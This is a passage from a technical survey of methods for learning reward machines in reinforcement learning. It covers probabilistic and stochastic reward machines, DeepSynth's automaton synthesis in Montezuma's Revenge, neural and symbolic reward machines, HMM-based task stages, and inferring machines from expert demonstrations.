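To decide whether two cells differ, the algorithm uses a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The test comes from Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. If some reward $\gamma$ occurred $n_\gamma$ times out of $N$ in one cell and $n'_\gamma$ times out of $N'$ in the other, the cells differ when

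$$\left|\frac{n_\gamma}{N}-\frac{n'_\gamma}{N'}\right| > \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{C}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N'}}\right).$$

The recommended $C$ is $1/M^3$, where $M$ is the total number of samples so far, so the test becomes stricter as data accumulate. With 100,000 samples in total, the threshold for the two cells under "then $o$" is 0.59. The observed frequencies of reward 1 are 0 and 0.905, which differ by more than the threshold, so the two prefixes lead to different states. About 90 observations in each cell would have been enough to show this, but separating a coffee machine that works 90% of the time from one that works 80% of the time would take about 7,000.

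Two prefixes are compatible if none of their cells differ. Compatibility is not transitive. For example, a frequency of 0.85 may be compatible with both 0.80 and 0.90 even though those two differ. The algorithm therefore assigns each prefix to the compatible prefix with the most data, and the states of the hypothesis machine come from these representatives. Transitions with too little data lead to a sink state.

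To fill a cell, the agent trains on a query automaton, as in AFRAI, and adds the results of every episode to the table. It can control the labels but not the rewards, so it has to make about 2,000 deliveries to collect 200 samples of what follows a rejected one.

Equivalence queries also work as in AFRAI, except that a counterexample is now a sequence of labels and rewards that the hypothesis rules out. If delivery always earns a reward of 1 in the hypothesis, the first rejection is a counterexample. If half of all deliveries fail in the hypothesis but the true failure rate is different, there is never a counterexample, because the hypothesis allows every trace that the true machine allows. Only the growing counts can correct the probability. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of episodes without a counterexample.

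### What the theorem and the tests establish

Dohmen and colleagues prove that the hypothesis almost surely converges to a machine that is correct on every attainable label sequence. They reuse an argument from Tappler and colleagues, whose result concerns processes in which the visible output determines the next state. The theorem therefore can't apply to the coffee machine with the invisible filling.

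The theorem also requires episodes of at least $k^2+1$ steps, where $k$ is the number of machine states. For a coffee task with a four-state machine, this is 17 steps, which may not be enough to reach the coffee and then the office. The bound makes sense if every label is available at every step. In a grid, the required length must also depend on the size of the environment, as it does in JIRP's bounds.

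A designer could instead move the randomness into the environment and keep a deterministic reward machine. Dohmen and colleagues show how to do this for an environment with $m$ states and a reward-deterministic machine with $n$ states. The new environment has $mn$ states, and the new machine has on the order of $2^n$. The theorem gives one construction of that size and does not rule out a smaller one, although they present it as proof that an exponential increase is necessary.

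The experiments were small. In the weak-coffee task, the algorithm learned a four-state machine in which a delivery earned 1 with an estimated probability of 0.91. It learned this and other small machines in less than a minute on a laptop. Running time grew exponentially with the number of machine states and linearly with the number of transitions. Enlarging the environment made little difference when labels depended on the agent's actions, because any label could then occur anywhere. When a larger environment made some labels very rare, the correct machine was harder to learn, because the test treats a cell without data as compatible with every other cell. Dohmen and colleagues suggest adding an oracle that identifies which label sequences are possible. They did not compare their algorithm with any other.

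### Stochastic reward machines

Corazza and colleagues keep the transitions deterministic but make the rewards random. In a stochastic reward machine, each pair of state and label has a probability distribution over an interval $[a,b]$, and the agent's reward is drawn from that distribution. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval contains a single number.

Their algorithm, Stochastic Reward Machine Inference (SRMI), has to know a bound on the noise, $\epsilon$, which is half the width of the widest interval. Corazza and colleagues suggest that this could come from the stated tolerance of a sensor. A machine is consistent with a trace if every observed reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the mean that the machine gives for that step. JIRP's formula needs only one change to express this. In place of a true-or-false variable for each possible reward, there is a real-valued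 variable $o_{p,\ell}$ for the mean reward on label $\ell$ in state $p$, with the constraint

$$x_{\lambda,p} \rightarrow |o_{p,\ell}-r| \le \epsilon.$$

An SMT solver replaces JIRP's SAT solver. In the coffee task with rewards from 0.9 to 1.1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the same transition gives rewards of 0.9 and 1.1, its mean reward must be exactly 1. A visit without coffee gives a reward of 0, so its mean reward must be between −0.1 and 0.1, which requires a second state. Further deliveries add no states, however many different rewards they give.

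When a trace contradicts the current machine, SRMI first tries to repair it by shifting the means. It searches for a new structure only if this fails. It then re-estimates every mean from all recorded traces, including those that JIRP would have discarded. This step is necessary because the constraints can leave a mean almost undetermined. In one of the paper's examples, one label gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another gives rewards between 10 and 100, so $\epsilon$ is 45. The solver could give the first label any mean from −44 to 45.

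The estimate is the midpoint between the lowest and highest observed reward, which keeps the machine consistent with the traces and is correct on average if the noise is symmetric. If a delivery earns a reward of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 1.1 otherwise, the midpoint is 1 but the true mean is 0.92. For such cases, the algorithm in the extended version that Corazza and colleagues posted in October 2025 keeps two copies of the machine, one with midpoints for detecting counterexamples and one with averages for training the agent.

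### When two rewards can be told apart

SRMI separates two distributions only if some pair of rewards from them is more than $2\epsilon$ apart, since otherwise a single mean fits both. Corazza and colleagues therefore assume that two of the task's distributions have the same mean if both fit inside one interval of width $2\epsilon$.

Suppose the reward for visiting the office is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with coffee and between 0.1 and 0.2 without it. The wider range gives $\epsilon = 0.5$. Both ranges fit inside $[0,1]$, but their means are 0.5 and 0.15, so the assumption fails. SRMI can explain every visit with one state and never learns that coffee matters. If the reward without coffee is instead uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.9, the means are equal and the agent loses nothing by treating the two cases alike.

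If all the ranges have the same width, the assumption always holds, because two ranges with different means cannot both fit inside an interval as wide as one of them. But the evidence can take a long time to appear. If rewards range from 0.9 to 1.1 in one state and from 0.95 to 1.15 in another, only about one in 32 pairs of rewards, one from each state, differs by more than 0.2. If the second range is 0.91 to 1.11, only one pair in 800 does.

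The designer's bound $\epsilon$ can be wrong. If it is set to 0.05 in the coffee task, rewards of 0.9 and 1.1 no longer fit the same transition, and the machine grows as it does in JIRP. If it is set to 0.6, a mean of 0.55 fits the rewards from every visit to the office, with or without coffee. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, eventually violates any bound. With $\epsilon$ at three standard deviations, the gap between the highest and lowest reward typically exceeds $2\epsilon$ after about 500 deliveries.

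SRMI converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards and to an optimal policy if the assumption holds and episodes are as long as JIRP's original exponential bound. The proof follows JIRP's.

### The SRMI experiments

Corazza and colleagues ran SRMI ten times in each of two environments. In Mining, the agent had to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market where prices varied, without stepping into a trap. In Harvest, it had to plant, water, harvest and sell a crop, and the average payment depended on whether conditions at harvest were good, medium or bad.

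The two baselines were JIRP and a version of JIRP with a simple remedy for noise. In the second, whenever the agent finds a counterexample, it repeats the same trajectory several times and passes the averaged rewards to JIRP's search.

| Environment | SRMI | Averaging | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | optimal policy | slower, with 20 repeats per counterexample | timed out |
| Harvest | optimal policy | stuck collecting 5 repeats | timed out |
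| Either, without noise | as good as the others | as good as the others | as good as the others |

Averaging failed in Harvest because the labels there recorded every transition and conditions changed at random, so the agent could rarely repeat a trajectory exactly. SRMI can use each trace without needing to repeat it. It also did much better than a deep Q-network that received the last 200 labels and a hierarchical learner given the true machine's structure. SRMI had a correct noise bound in all of these runs, so they do not show how accurate the bound must be.

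### Which method suits which kind of noise

The two definitions overlap, and a few variants of the coffee task show where each method stops working.

| Variant | Dohmen and colleagues | Corazza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery pays 0.9 or 1.1 | learnable, with an end state for each amount | learnable |
| Delivery pays any amount from 0.9 to 1.1 | not learnable, since amounts rarely repeat | learnable |
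| One coffee in ten is weak and earns 0 | learnable | representable, but SRMI cannot find the machine |
| As above, but the agent may replace a rejected coffee | learnable | not representable |

In the third variant, a stochastic reward machine could give a reward of 1 or 0 at random for each delivery. But then $\epsilon$ is 0.5, and the reward of 0 for arriving without coffee lies inside the range for a delivery. A one-state machine with a mean reward of 0.5 for every visit to the office is consistent with all traces, so SRMI returns it.

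The fourth variant needs a random transition. A second trip has an expected reward of 0.9 after a rejection and 0 after an accepted delivery. A stochastic reward machine is in the same state in both cases because the labels are the same, so at best it can give the average for a second delivery, $0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.09$, which is wrong in both cases. A probabilistic reward machine uses the reward from the first delivery to choose the next state.

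If rewards are continuous, a designer could round them to a few values before using the method of Dohmen and colleagues. The rounding would have to be coarse enough for values to repeat and fine enough to preserve the differences that matter, so choosing it again requires some knowledge of the noise.

### Later work on random machines

Research since then has mostly studied how well an agent can act when it already has a random machine. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) bounds the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. The bound does not grow with the number of machine states, but the agent has to know the machine's transition probabilities.

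*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) drops that requirement and allows random transitions and rewards in the same machine. In its laundry task, a washing machine starts 95% of the time if the agent has an access card and 1% of the time otherwise. The agent observes the reward machine's state at every step, so it only has to learn the probabilities. One version of the algorithm estimates the environment and the reward machine separately, which gives it a smaller regret bound than a standard method that treats each pair of environment and machine states as a single state. For a grid with 108 squares, four actions, and a reward machine with four states and three relevant labels, the main term of the bound is about a quarter as large as the standard method's.

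*Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a given probabilistic machine. The agent can bring coffee or soda to the office. Soda always gives a reward of 1, while coffee is bad one time in ten and then gives 0.1 instead of 1. However, a flower pot that the agent must not knock over blocks every route from the soda to the office. Someone who knows this can write it as a rule in temporal logic, and the algorithm combines the rule with the machine so that an episode ends as soon as the agent picks up soda. The agent then spends no time exploring that branch, and still converges to an optimal policy if the rule is true. Adding the same knowledge to the machine by hand would require new states and transition probabilities, which Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues describe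 as difficult and error-prone to work out.

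## DeepSynth: event detection and task structure from raw observations

An agent that sees only camera images has no event vocabulary and no labelling function. It therefore has no event traces from which to infer a machine, and without a machine it can't tell which differences between two images matter to the reward. Guessing a vocabulary is risky because a single false event can mean that no machine fits the rewards, as in the obstacle example of Verginis and colleagues.

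*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to avoid this circularity. The agent treats every contact with an object as an event, then uses reinforcement learning to find which contacts lead to reward. *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method.

### From screen images to an automaton

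The main example is the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player's character has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, climb down a second ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key, which opens a door. Getting the key earns 100 points and opening the door earns 300, but none of the earlier steps earn any. Plain deep Q-learning (DQN) never scored in this game.

DeepSynth first needs a segmentation program to divide the screen into objects, such as the rope, the ladders and the key. The labelling function reports an object when its pixels overlap with the character's in any of the last four frames. The objects don't need meaningful names, so the rope could be called "object 3".

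A program synthesis algorithm then looks for a small automaton that accepts all the recorded sequences of contacts. Like JIRP, it uses a SAT solver and starts with one state, adding more as needed. The sequences contain only examples of what can happen, so a one-state automaton that accepts everything would fit them all. To rule this out, the algorithm lists every pair of consecutive symbols that the candidate automaton allows but the sequences do not contain, forbids those pairs, and searches again.

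Suppose the only trace is rope, right ladder, key. An automaton with one state also allows the key followed by the rope, which never happened. Once the algorithm has forbidden all pairs that never occurred, the smallest automaton is a chain of four states. For long traces, the solver starts with only the distinct runs of three consecutive symbols. If the resulting automaton rejects a full trace, the algorithm adds the shortest rejected prefix of that trace to the solver's input and tries again.

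This search does not use rewards, which helps when they are very rare. Until the agent reaches the key, all its rewards are zero, so JIRP would keep a one-state machine. DeepSynth's automaton, however, already records that the rope can lead to the right ladder.

### Using the automaton to explore

The agent has a separate neural network for each state of the automaton. When a contact moves the automaton to a new state, the agent switches to that state's network. Each network's value estimates feed into the training targets of the network before it, so the points for the key gradually raise the value of the moves that lead to the key. Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried a single network that received the automaton state as an input, but it performed poorly.

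The agent also earns an extra reward, always smaller than the game's own rewards, the first time it enters each automaton state in an episode. This encourages the agent to return to the furthest point it has reached, where random moves have a better chance of touching something new. Touching a new object triggers another synthesis, which adds to the automaton. Because the new automaton still allows everything the old one did, the agent keeps its existing networks and adds one for each new state. LRM, by contrast, relearns its policy from scratch when its machine changes.

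In Montezuma's Revenge, random exploration often got as far as the right ladder. The final automaton had seven states and included a shortcut in which the character jumps to the rope without using the middle ladder. The paper reports the following results, with curves averaged over five runs.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSynth | converged after 300,000 episodes |
| h-DQN (hierarchical, with intrinsic rewards) | opened a door after 2 million steps |
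| FeUdal (hierarchical) | opened a door after 100 million steps |
| LSTM | opened a door after 200 million steps |
| DQN, Option-Critic, LRM | no progress |
| DeepSynth without the extra reward | no progress |

Hasanbeig and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in training iterations. The 2019 abstract compares DeepSynth with "existing approaches", while the journal version compares it only with methods that rely solely on deep reinforcement learning. The size of the cut depends on the baseline and on whether DeepSynth's 300,000 iterations are steps or episodes. If they are steps, DeepSynth was more than 300 times as fast as FeUdal but only about seven times as fast as h-DQN. If they are episodes, the unit given in the results table, and each lasts 100 steps, DeepSynth needed 30 million steps and was slower than h-DQN. The agent's exploration schedule runs for 150,000 frames, which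 suggests that the iterations are steps.

The last row of the table shows that the automaton did not help as a memory alone, since the agent did not even reach the key without the extra reward. LRM also lacked this reward, so its failure is weak evidence against its way of inferring machines. Hasanbeig and colleagues also say it is uncertain whether rewards in this game depend on history.

Seven crafting tasks on a grid modelled on Minecraft tested history-dependent rewards more directly. DeepSynth solved all seven in 20 to 70 episodes. DQN needed 35 to 50 episodes on four of them and timed out on the other three. On three tasks, DeepSynth's automaton had six states where three would have been enough, because it records every object the agent touches on the way to a reward, including those the task doesn't require.

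People supplied several parts of the approach, although the paper calls it "fully-unsupervised". Hasanbeig and colleagues assumed that an off-the-shelf segmentation program would find suitable objects, and they chose pixel overlap as the definition of an event. They left the skull out of the vocabulary because touching it kills the character, and they used the emulator's count of remaining lives to reset the automaton. In the Minecraft tasks, they supplied the whole vocabulary.

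### Training the detector through the machine

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) instead give the agent the machine without specifying what its symbols look like. For instance, the machine might require the agent to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, although the agent can't recognise any of them.

A neural network takes each image and gives a probability to every symbol. The agent can't simply pick the likeliest symbol and run the machine, because the choice is all-or-nothing and gives no gradient for training the network. Umili and colleagues therefore run the machine on the probabilities. Let $p_t(i)$ be the probability of symbol $i$ at step $t$, and let $q_t$ be a row of probabilities, one for each machine state. With a transition matrix $M_i$ for every symbol and a matrix $M_r$ that gives the reward for each state, the update is

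$$q_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\,q_{t-1}M_i, \qquad r_t=q_tM_r.$$

Prob-IRM updates its beliefs in much the same way, but here every operation is differentiable. The agent compares the predicted rewards $r_t$ with the observed ones and backpropagates the error through the matrices to the network.

Suppose the network sees two images in the coffee task and assigns a probability of 0.5 to $c$ in the first and 0.5 to $o$ in the second. The machine then predicts a delivery with probability 0.25. If the agent receives the delivery reward, the cross-entropy error is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$. Raising the probability of $c$ in the first image to 0.9 lowers the error to 0.80, so training pushes that probability up, even though nobody has labelled either image.

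This works badly when the only reward comes at the end. In the task with three items, the network would learn nothing from a failed episode, and from a successful one it would learn only that the last image showed one of the three. Umili and colleagues instead used rewards that rise as the machine gets closer to its final state. A simulator can give such rewards because its program tracks what the agent has touched. In a real building, giving them would require a system that can already detect the events.

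They tested the method on two versions of a grid with several items. In one, the agent saw its coordinates, and in the other, it saw a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. Over five runs per task, the method earned rewards between those of a recurrent network and those of an agent with a correct detector, usually closer to the agent with the correct detector. The recurrent network didn't have the machine, so part of the method's advantage over it comes from that extra knowledge.

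### Why symbols can swap names

A model may predict every reward correctly while mapping observations to the wrong symbols. In the task with three items, suppose the network labels the door as lava and the lava as a door. Since the order doesn't matter, the machine still advances at the right moments and predicts every reward correctly. More data from the same task cannot correct the swap. Researchers call such a mapping a reasoning shortcut.

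In this example, the three required items can exchange names in $3! = 6$ ways. The gem and the empty cell have no effect, so the network can give each of them either of the two remaining names, in $2^2 = 4$ ways. Therefore, of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways to map five symbols to five names, $6 \times 4 = 24$ reproduce every reward, and only one is correct.

Tasks with a fixed order are less ambiguous. In the coffee task, swapping $c$ and $o$ would make the machine predict a reward for visiting the office first, so the rewards rule out that swap. Umili and colleagues counted the mappings that fit their tasks under every possible sequence of symbols. They found an average of 27.3 for tasks that only required visits and 6 for tasks that also had forbidden items. Their algorithm took less than a second per task on average, while a brute-force search took about seven minutes.

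A swap does not harm the policy for the task the network trained on, but it misleads anyone who reads the machine's state, and the detector will fail if the next task is to visit the door and then the pickaxe. Training on several tasks should remove some of the ambiguity, because a wrong mapping would have to fit them all. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn one labelling function for many tasks, and reports that this also helps the machines work better when rewards are rare.

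Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, removed the need for a known machine by training the matrices along with the detector. A temperature setting pushes each row of a matrix towards a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the result resembles an ordinary automaton. On the same kinds of task, the method generally got more reward than recurrent networks, especially when there were items to avoid. Having 30 states available instead of 5 made little difference. However, the experiments gave the learner the true number of symbols, which was five.

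The names now carry no information. If the learner exchanges two symbols in the detector and the corresponding matrices in the machine, all its predictions stay the same. Five symbols therefore have at least $5! = 120$ equally good namings, even in a task with a fixed order. To find out what "symbol 3" means, a person has to look at the images that trigger it.

### Task stages as hidden states

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) still uses a given labelling function, but its method finds the stages of the task before using any labels. In the paper's example, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid has to collect coffee, serve it to a guest on a couch, turn on the television and go upstairs. The agent sees its square and whether it has received a reward, but not the task stage. With five stages, there are 125 combinations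 of square and stage.

When the agent moves at random, these combinations form a hidden Markov model, a process whose state changes at random and is only partly visible. The Baum–Welch algorithm fits such a model by alternately estimating how likely each hidden state was at every moment and adjusting the transition probabilities to match. Each round makes the observed data at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can settle on a local optimum.

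In the simpler task of bringing coffee to an office, the same office square sometimes gives a reward and sometimes doesn't, and a model with one stage can't predict which. If the model moves to a second stage whenever the agent crosses the coffee square, it can predict every reward. Fitting the model therefore identifies that square as important without a label for coffee.

A poor starting point would make this fit slow, so Abate and colleagues first estimate how the agent moves around the grid, ignoring the task. They then start the full model with one copy of this estimate for each possible stage and add a small probability of moving between copies. The user must supply an upper limit on the number of stages. If the limit is too high, the model contains duplicate stages that are easy to spot.

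The method uses labels when it extracts the automaton. If two moves from the same combination of square and stage produce the same label, they must lead to the same stage, because the automaton is deterministic. The method merges the stages that such moves lead to until no more can be merged. For the 125 combinations in the example, this took 0.43 seconds.

The last step removes labels that the task may not need. For instance, if the agent has to cross a carpet to reach the coffee, the automaton may include the carpet as a stage. The method merges the states connected by edges labelled "carpet" and keeps the simpler automaton if it still classifies every recorded episode correctly. This favours a small set of labels but can't prove that the carpet is irrelevant.

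Fitting the model takes most of the time. Abate and colleagues compared their method with an older SAT-based algorithm, which timed out after 150,000 seconds on a five-state task in a 3-by-3 grid. Their method handled five-state tasks in grids of up to 5 by 5, but it timed out at that size in a later comparison by Wu and colleagues.

The training data also had to include many successes. Abate and colleagues chose episodes long enough for a randomly moving agent to complete the task 20% to 50% of the time. Random play almost never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge, so this method would have almost no rewards to learn from in that game.

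### Formulas in place of labels

Krug and Neider's successor to JIRP needs no labels, because each edge carries a condition on the raw state, called a guard. They call the machines symbolic reward machines. An earlier design with the same name, in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), has guards that can refer to the agent's whole trajectory. In that design, the user supplies the machine's structure and the algorithm only fills in missing values.

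The 2026 learner, LSRM, follows JIRP's loop. In one version, the user supplies a list of possible guards and the solver determines where they go. In the other, the user supplies only a template, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate, and the solver also sets the limits.

Suppose the agent moves along a corridor and, in the same machine state, gets a reward of 1 at positions 5.2 and 5.9 and nothing at 4.8 and 6.3. A guard of the form $b_1 \le x < b_2$ fits if $4.8 < b_1 \le 5.2$ and $5.9 < b_2 \le 6.3$. The solver can choose any values in these ranges. If the true limits are 5 and 6 and the solver picks 4.9 and 6.2, the agent will eventually stop at 6.1, receive nothing and produce a counterexample that narrows the range. This is why the learned edges in the continuous office were close to the true ones but not exact.

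Krug and Neider define each guard as "inside this box and outside all the others", so two guards can never hold at once, even if their boxes overlap. Otherwise, an observation inside two boxes would leave it unclear which edge the machine should take, and checking every possible observation for overlaps would slow the solver badly. If an observation satisfies no guard, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

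Krug and Neider prove that LSRM converges to a correct machine if the template can express the true guards and the agent sees every possible sequence of observations infinitely often. If the environment has finitely many states, the policy also converges to an optimal one.

The experiments used an office grid with 165 squares, a continuous version of it, and a modified Mountain Car in which the car had to climb the hill on the right, return to the valley and almost stop, and then climb the hill on the left.

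| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same machine given, with guards or with labels | identical performance with the same random seeds |
| LSRM in the office grid | optimal policy with either version |
| LSRM in the continuous environments | good but not optimal policies |
| Q-learning, and DQN with the last 100 observations | poor on all tasks tested |

The identical performance in the first row is expected in theory, since replacing each guard with a label gives the same algorithm. It shows that using guards does not reduce performance when somebody has already written them. Krug and Neider did not compare LSRM with JIRP, so it remains unclear how much longer the agent needs when it has to find the events as well as the machine.

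Their main office task also made the events fairly easy to find, because each of the three stops gave a different reward (1, 2 and 10) on arrival. But picking up coffee gives no reward, so the solver would have to locate the coffee machine by comparing rewarded and unrewarded deliveries. It could use any box that separates the two until a counterexample ruled that box out.

Boxes suit observations with a few meaningful numbers, such as a position and a speed. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, so a single box would need 24,576 limits. Even then, it could not express a simple condition like "the character is touching the key" for every position of the key.

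### What people still supply

Each route replaces some of the designer's work and leaves the rest.

| Method | What it learns | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSynth | an automaton of contacts | a segmentation program, the definition of a contact, and the objects to leave out |
| Neural reward machines | the event detector | the machine, its list of symbols, and rewards for progress |
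| Fully learnable version | the detector and the machine | the number of symbols, a number of states, and an interpretation of the symbols |
| Hidden Markov models | the stages and how the environment behaves | the labelling function and an upper limit on the number of stages |
| Symbolic reward machines | the machine and the limits in its guards | the template and the number of guards per state |

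Shehab and colleagues treat both the machine and the labelling function as unknown, but their method relies on another kind of human input, state trajectories from an expert at the task.

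## Inferring machines from an expert's behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is shown an expert's actions but not the rewards, and has to find a reward that explains those actions. It usually has a model of how the environment works, including the probability that an action leads from one position to another.

The problem has no unique answer. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out, many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert. A common remedy is to assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

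$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\lambda\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Under this maximum-entropy assumption, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, which takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. With a zero reward, this policy is purely random, so a zero reward no longer fits an expert who has preferences.

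Tasks with memory cause a further difficulty. In the coffee task, an expert in the hallway sometimes heads for the coffee machine and sometimes for the office. A learner that looks for a reward based on position alone will average the two and infer that the expert has no preference. To separate them, it needs to know the stage of the task, which it cannot observe. But behaviour also contains evidence that is missing from the rewards. The expert changes direction straight after picking up the coffee, even though picking it up earns no reward.

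### Telling stages apart by the expert's actions

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents a method based on such changes of direction. The learner has the labelling function, which here gives every position exactly one proposition, and the expert's prefix tree policy $\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a\mid s,\sigma)$, which is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in position $s$ after the label sequence $\sigma$. The policy is defined for every attainable label sequence and every position where that sequence can end.

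The expert knows the machine state and chooses actions from the position and that state alone. If $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the state that the machine reaches after reading $\sigma$, then

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a\mid s,\sigma)=\pi(a\mid s,\,\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)).$$

So if the expert acts differently in the same position after $\sigma$ and after $\sigma'$, the two sequences must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example.

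An example is a corridor of three squares, with the coffee machine on the left, a hallway labelled $h$ in the middle and the office on the right. The expert starts in the hallway and can move left or right, and only the first delivery earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=1$, the values used in all of the 2025 experiments, the expert's choices in the hallway are as follows.

| Labels so far | Goes to the coffee machine | Goes to the office |
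|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| $h, c, h$ | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| $h, c, h, o, h$ | 50% | 50% |

After the delivery, no reward remains, so the expert moves at random. All three rows differ, which gives three negative examples and rules out every machine with fewer than three states. JIRP reached three states only after it encountered an unrewarded second delivery.

As in JIRP, a SAT solver searches for the smallest machine that fits. In place of JIRP's constraints on rewards, each negative example adds a constraint that keeps two sequences apart. In the notation of JIRP's formula, it is

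$$\neg\,(x_{\sigma,q}\wedge x_{\sigma',q})\quad\text{for every machine state } q.$$

An expert can act identically at two different stages, so no constraint forces two sequences into the same state. Sequences share a state only because the search is biased towards fewer states. A designer who knows that repeating a label never matters can add a constraint to enforce this, as in LRM. The learner then needs only the shortest version of each negative example.

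The solver finds the machine's states and transitions but not its rewards. To find the rewards, the learner applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to pairs of position and machine state, allowing the reward to depend only on the machine state and the label.

### Which machines behaviour can identify

Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy there. No learner can distinguish such machines by watching the expert, however long it watches. Machines that give the same rewards on every attainable sequence are always policy-equivalent, but some machines that give different rewards are too.

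For example, a second machine for the coffee task could give a reward of 0.495 for picking up the coffee, −0.005 for each further step while the expert carries it, and 0.5 for delivering it. With $\gamma=0.99$, these rewards have the same discounted total as a single reward of 1 on delivery, whatever route the expert takes. Both machines therefore have the same optimal policy, and an observer can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether the task rewards picking up the coffee or only delivering it.

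Within this limit, a finite part of the prefix tree is enough. If the environment has $|S|$ positions and the true machine has at most $u_{\max}$ states, the learner needs the expert's policy only for label sequences of length up to

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2.$$

The proof resembles the one Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues used to shorten JIRP's episode bound. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations of a position, a state of the true machine and a state of the learned one. Cutting the loops out of a longer sequence doesn't change where it ends, so every negative example can be shortened to at most this length.

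In the first experiments, the learner had the expert's exact policy. The patrol tasks required visiting four rooms in order, and the block tasks required a robot to build certain stacks from three coloured blocks.

| Task | Positions | Sufficient depth | Depth used | Negative examples | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.8 |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.9 |
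| Build three stacks in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.6 |
| Build two stacks, avoid a third | 60 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.5 |

In the first three tasks, the solver used a small fraction of the sufficient depth and returned only the true machine, with its states numbered in different ways. The patrol task was harder in the hallway, even though the grid was smaller, because the shortest path to the last machine state grew from three labels to five. On the plain patrol task, allowing repeated labels to matter raised the number of negative examples from 7,264 to 168,341.

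The fourth task shows that a policy-equivalent machine can merge success and failure into one state. The task's true machine has four states. If the robot builds the two stacks in order, it enters a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it builds the forbidden stack, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both final states the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The solver merged the two and returned a machine with three states. Its states and arrows don't separate success from failure, and only the rewards for entering the merged state can do so, since a single reward of about 100 can replace the endless series of ones. When Shehab and colleagues asked for four states at the same depth, they got more than 1,000 solutions.

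### From exact policies to demonstrations

In practice the learner sees demonstrations and has to estimate the policy from how often the expert took each action. Estimated frequencies almost always differ a little, so nearly every pair of sequences would look like a negative example. The learner therefore accepts a pair only if the difference is statistically convincing. Suppose the expert visited a position $n_1$ times after one sequence and $n_2$ times after the other, and let $\epsilon$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. With $|A|$ actions, the pair counts if

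$$(2^{|A|}-2)\big(e^{-n_1\epsilon^2/2}+e^{-n_2\epsilon^2/2}\big)\le\alpha,$$

where the user chooses $\alpha$.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how decisive the expert is. In the corridor, if the expert moved in the right direction 95% of the time both before and after the pickup, 11 visits for each sequence would be enough at $\alpha=0.05$. The expert in the table above is barely better than random, because a reward of 1 is small next to the entropy bonus at $\lambda=1$. With its probabilities, it takes more than 11,000 visits to separate "no coffee yet" from "carrying coffee", and about 44,000 to separate "carrying coffee" from "delivered".

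Some incorrect negative examples will still pass the test, and a single one can rule out the true machine. Shehab and colleagues therefore switch to weighted MAX-SAT, which must return a proper deterministic machine but only has to satisfy as many negative examples as possible. Prob-IRM tolerates bad traces in a similar way.

On the task with three stacks, they simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each and counted the machines that remained.

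| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

The last two candidates are both the true machine, with its states numbered in two different ways. From 5,000 demonstrations on, the only other candidate differed from the true machine in a single transition, and ruling it out took between 100,000 and a million demonstrations.

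On the task with a forbidden stack, 1,000 demonstrations left four candidate machines, and a million left the same number. In the surviving wrong machine, building the forbidden stack after the first correct one has no effect. A 20-step demonstration could have ruled this machine out, but good demonstrations contain little evidence about mistakes the expert avoids. The expert seldom builds the forbidden stack, and when it does, it then moves at random and rarely produces the sequence that would expose the error.

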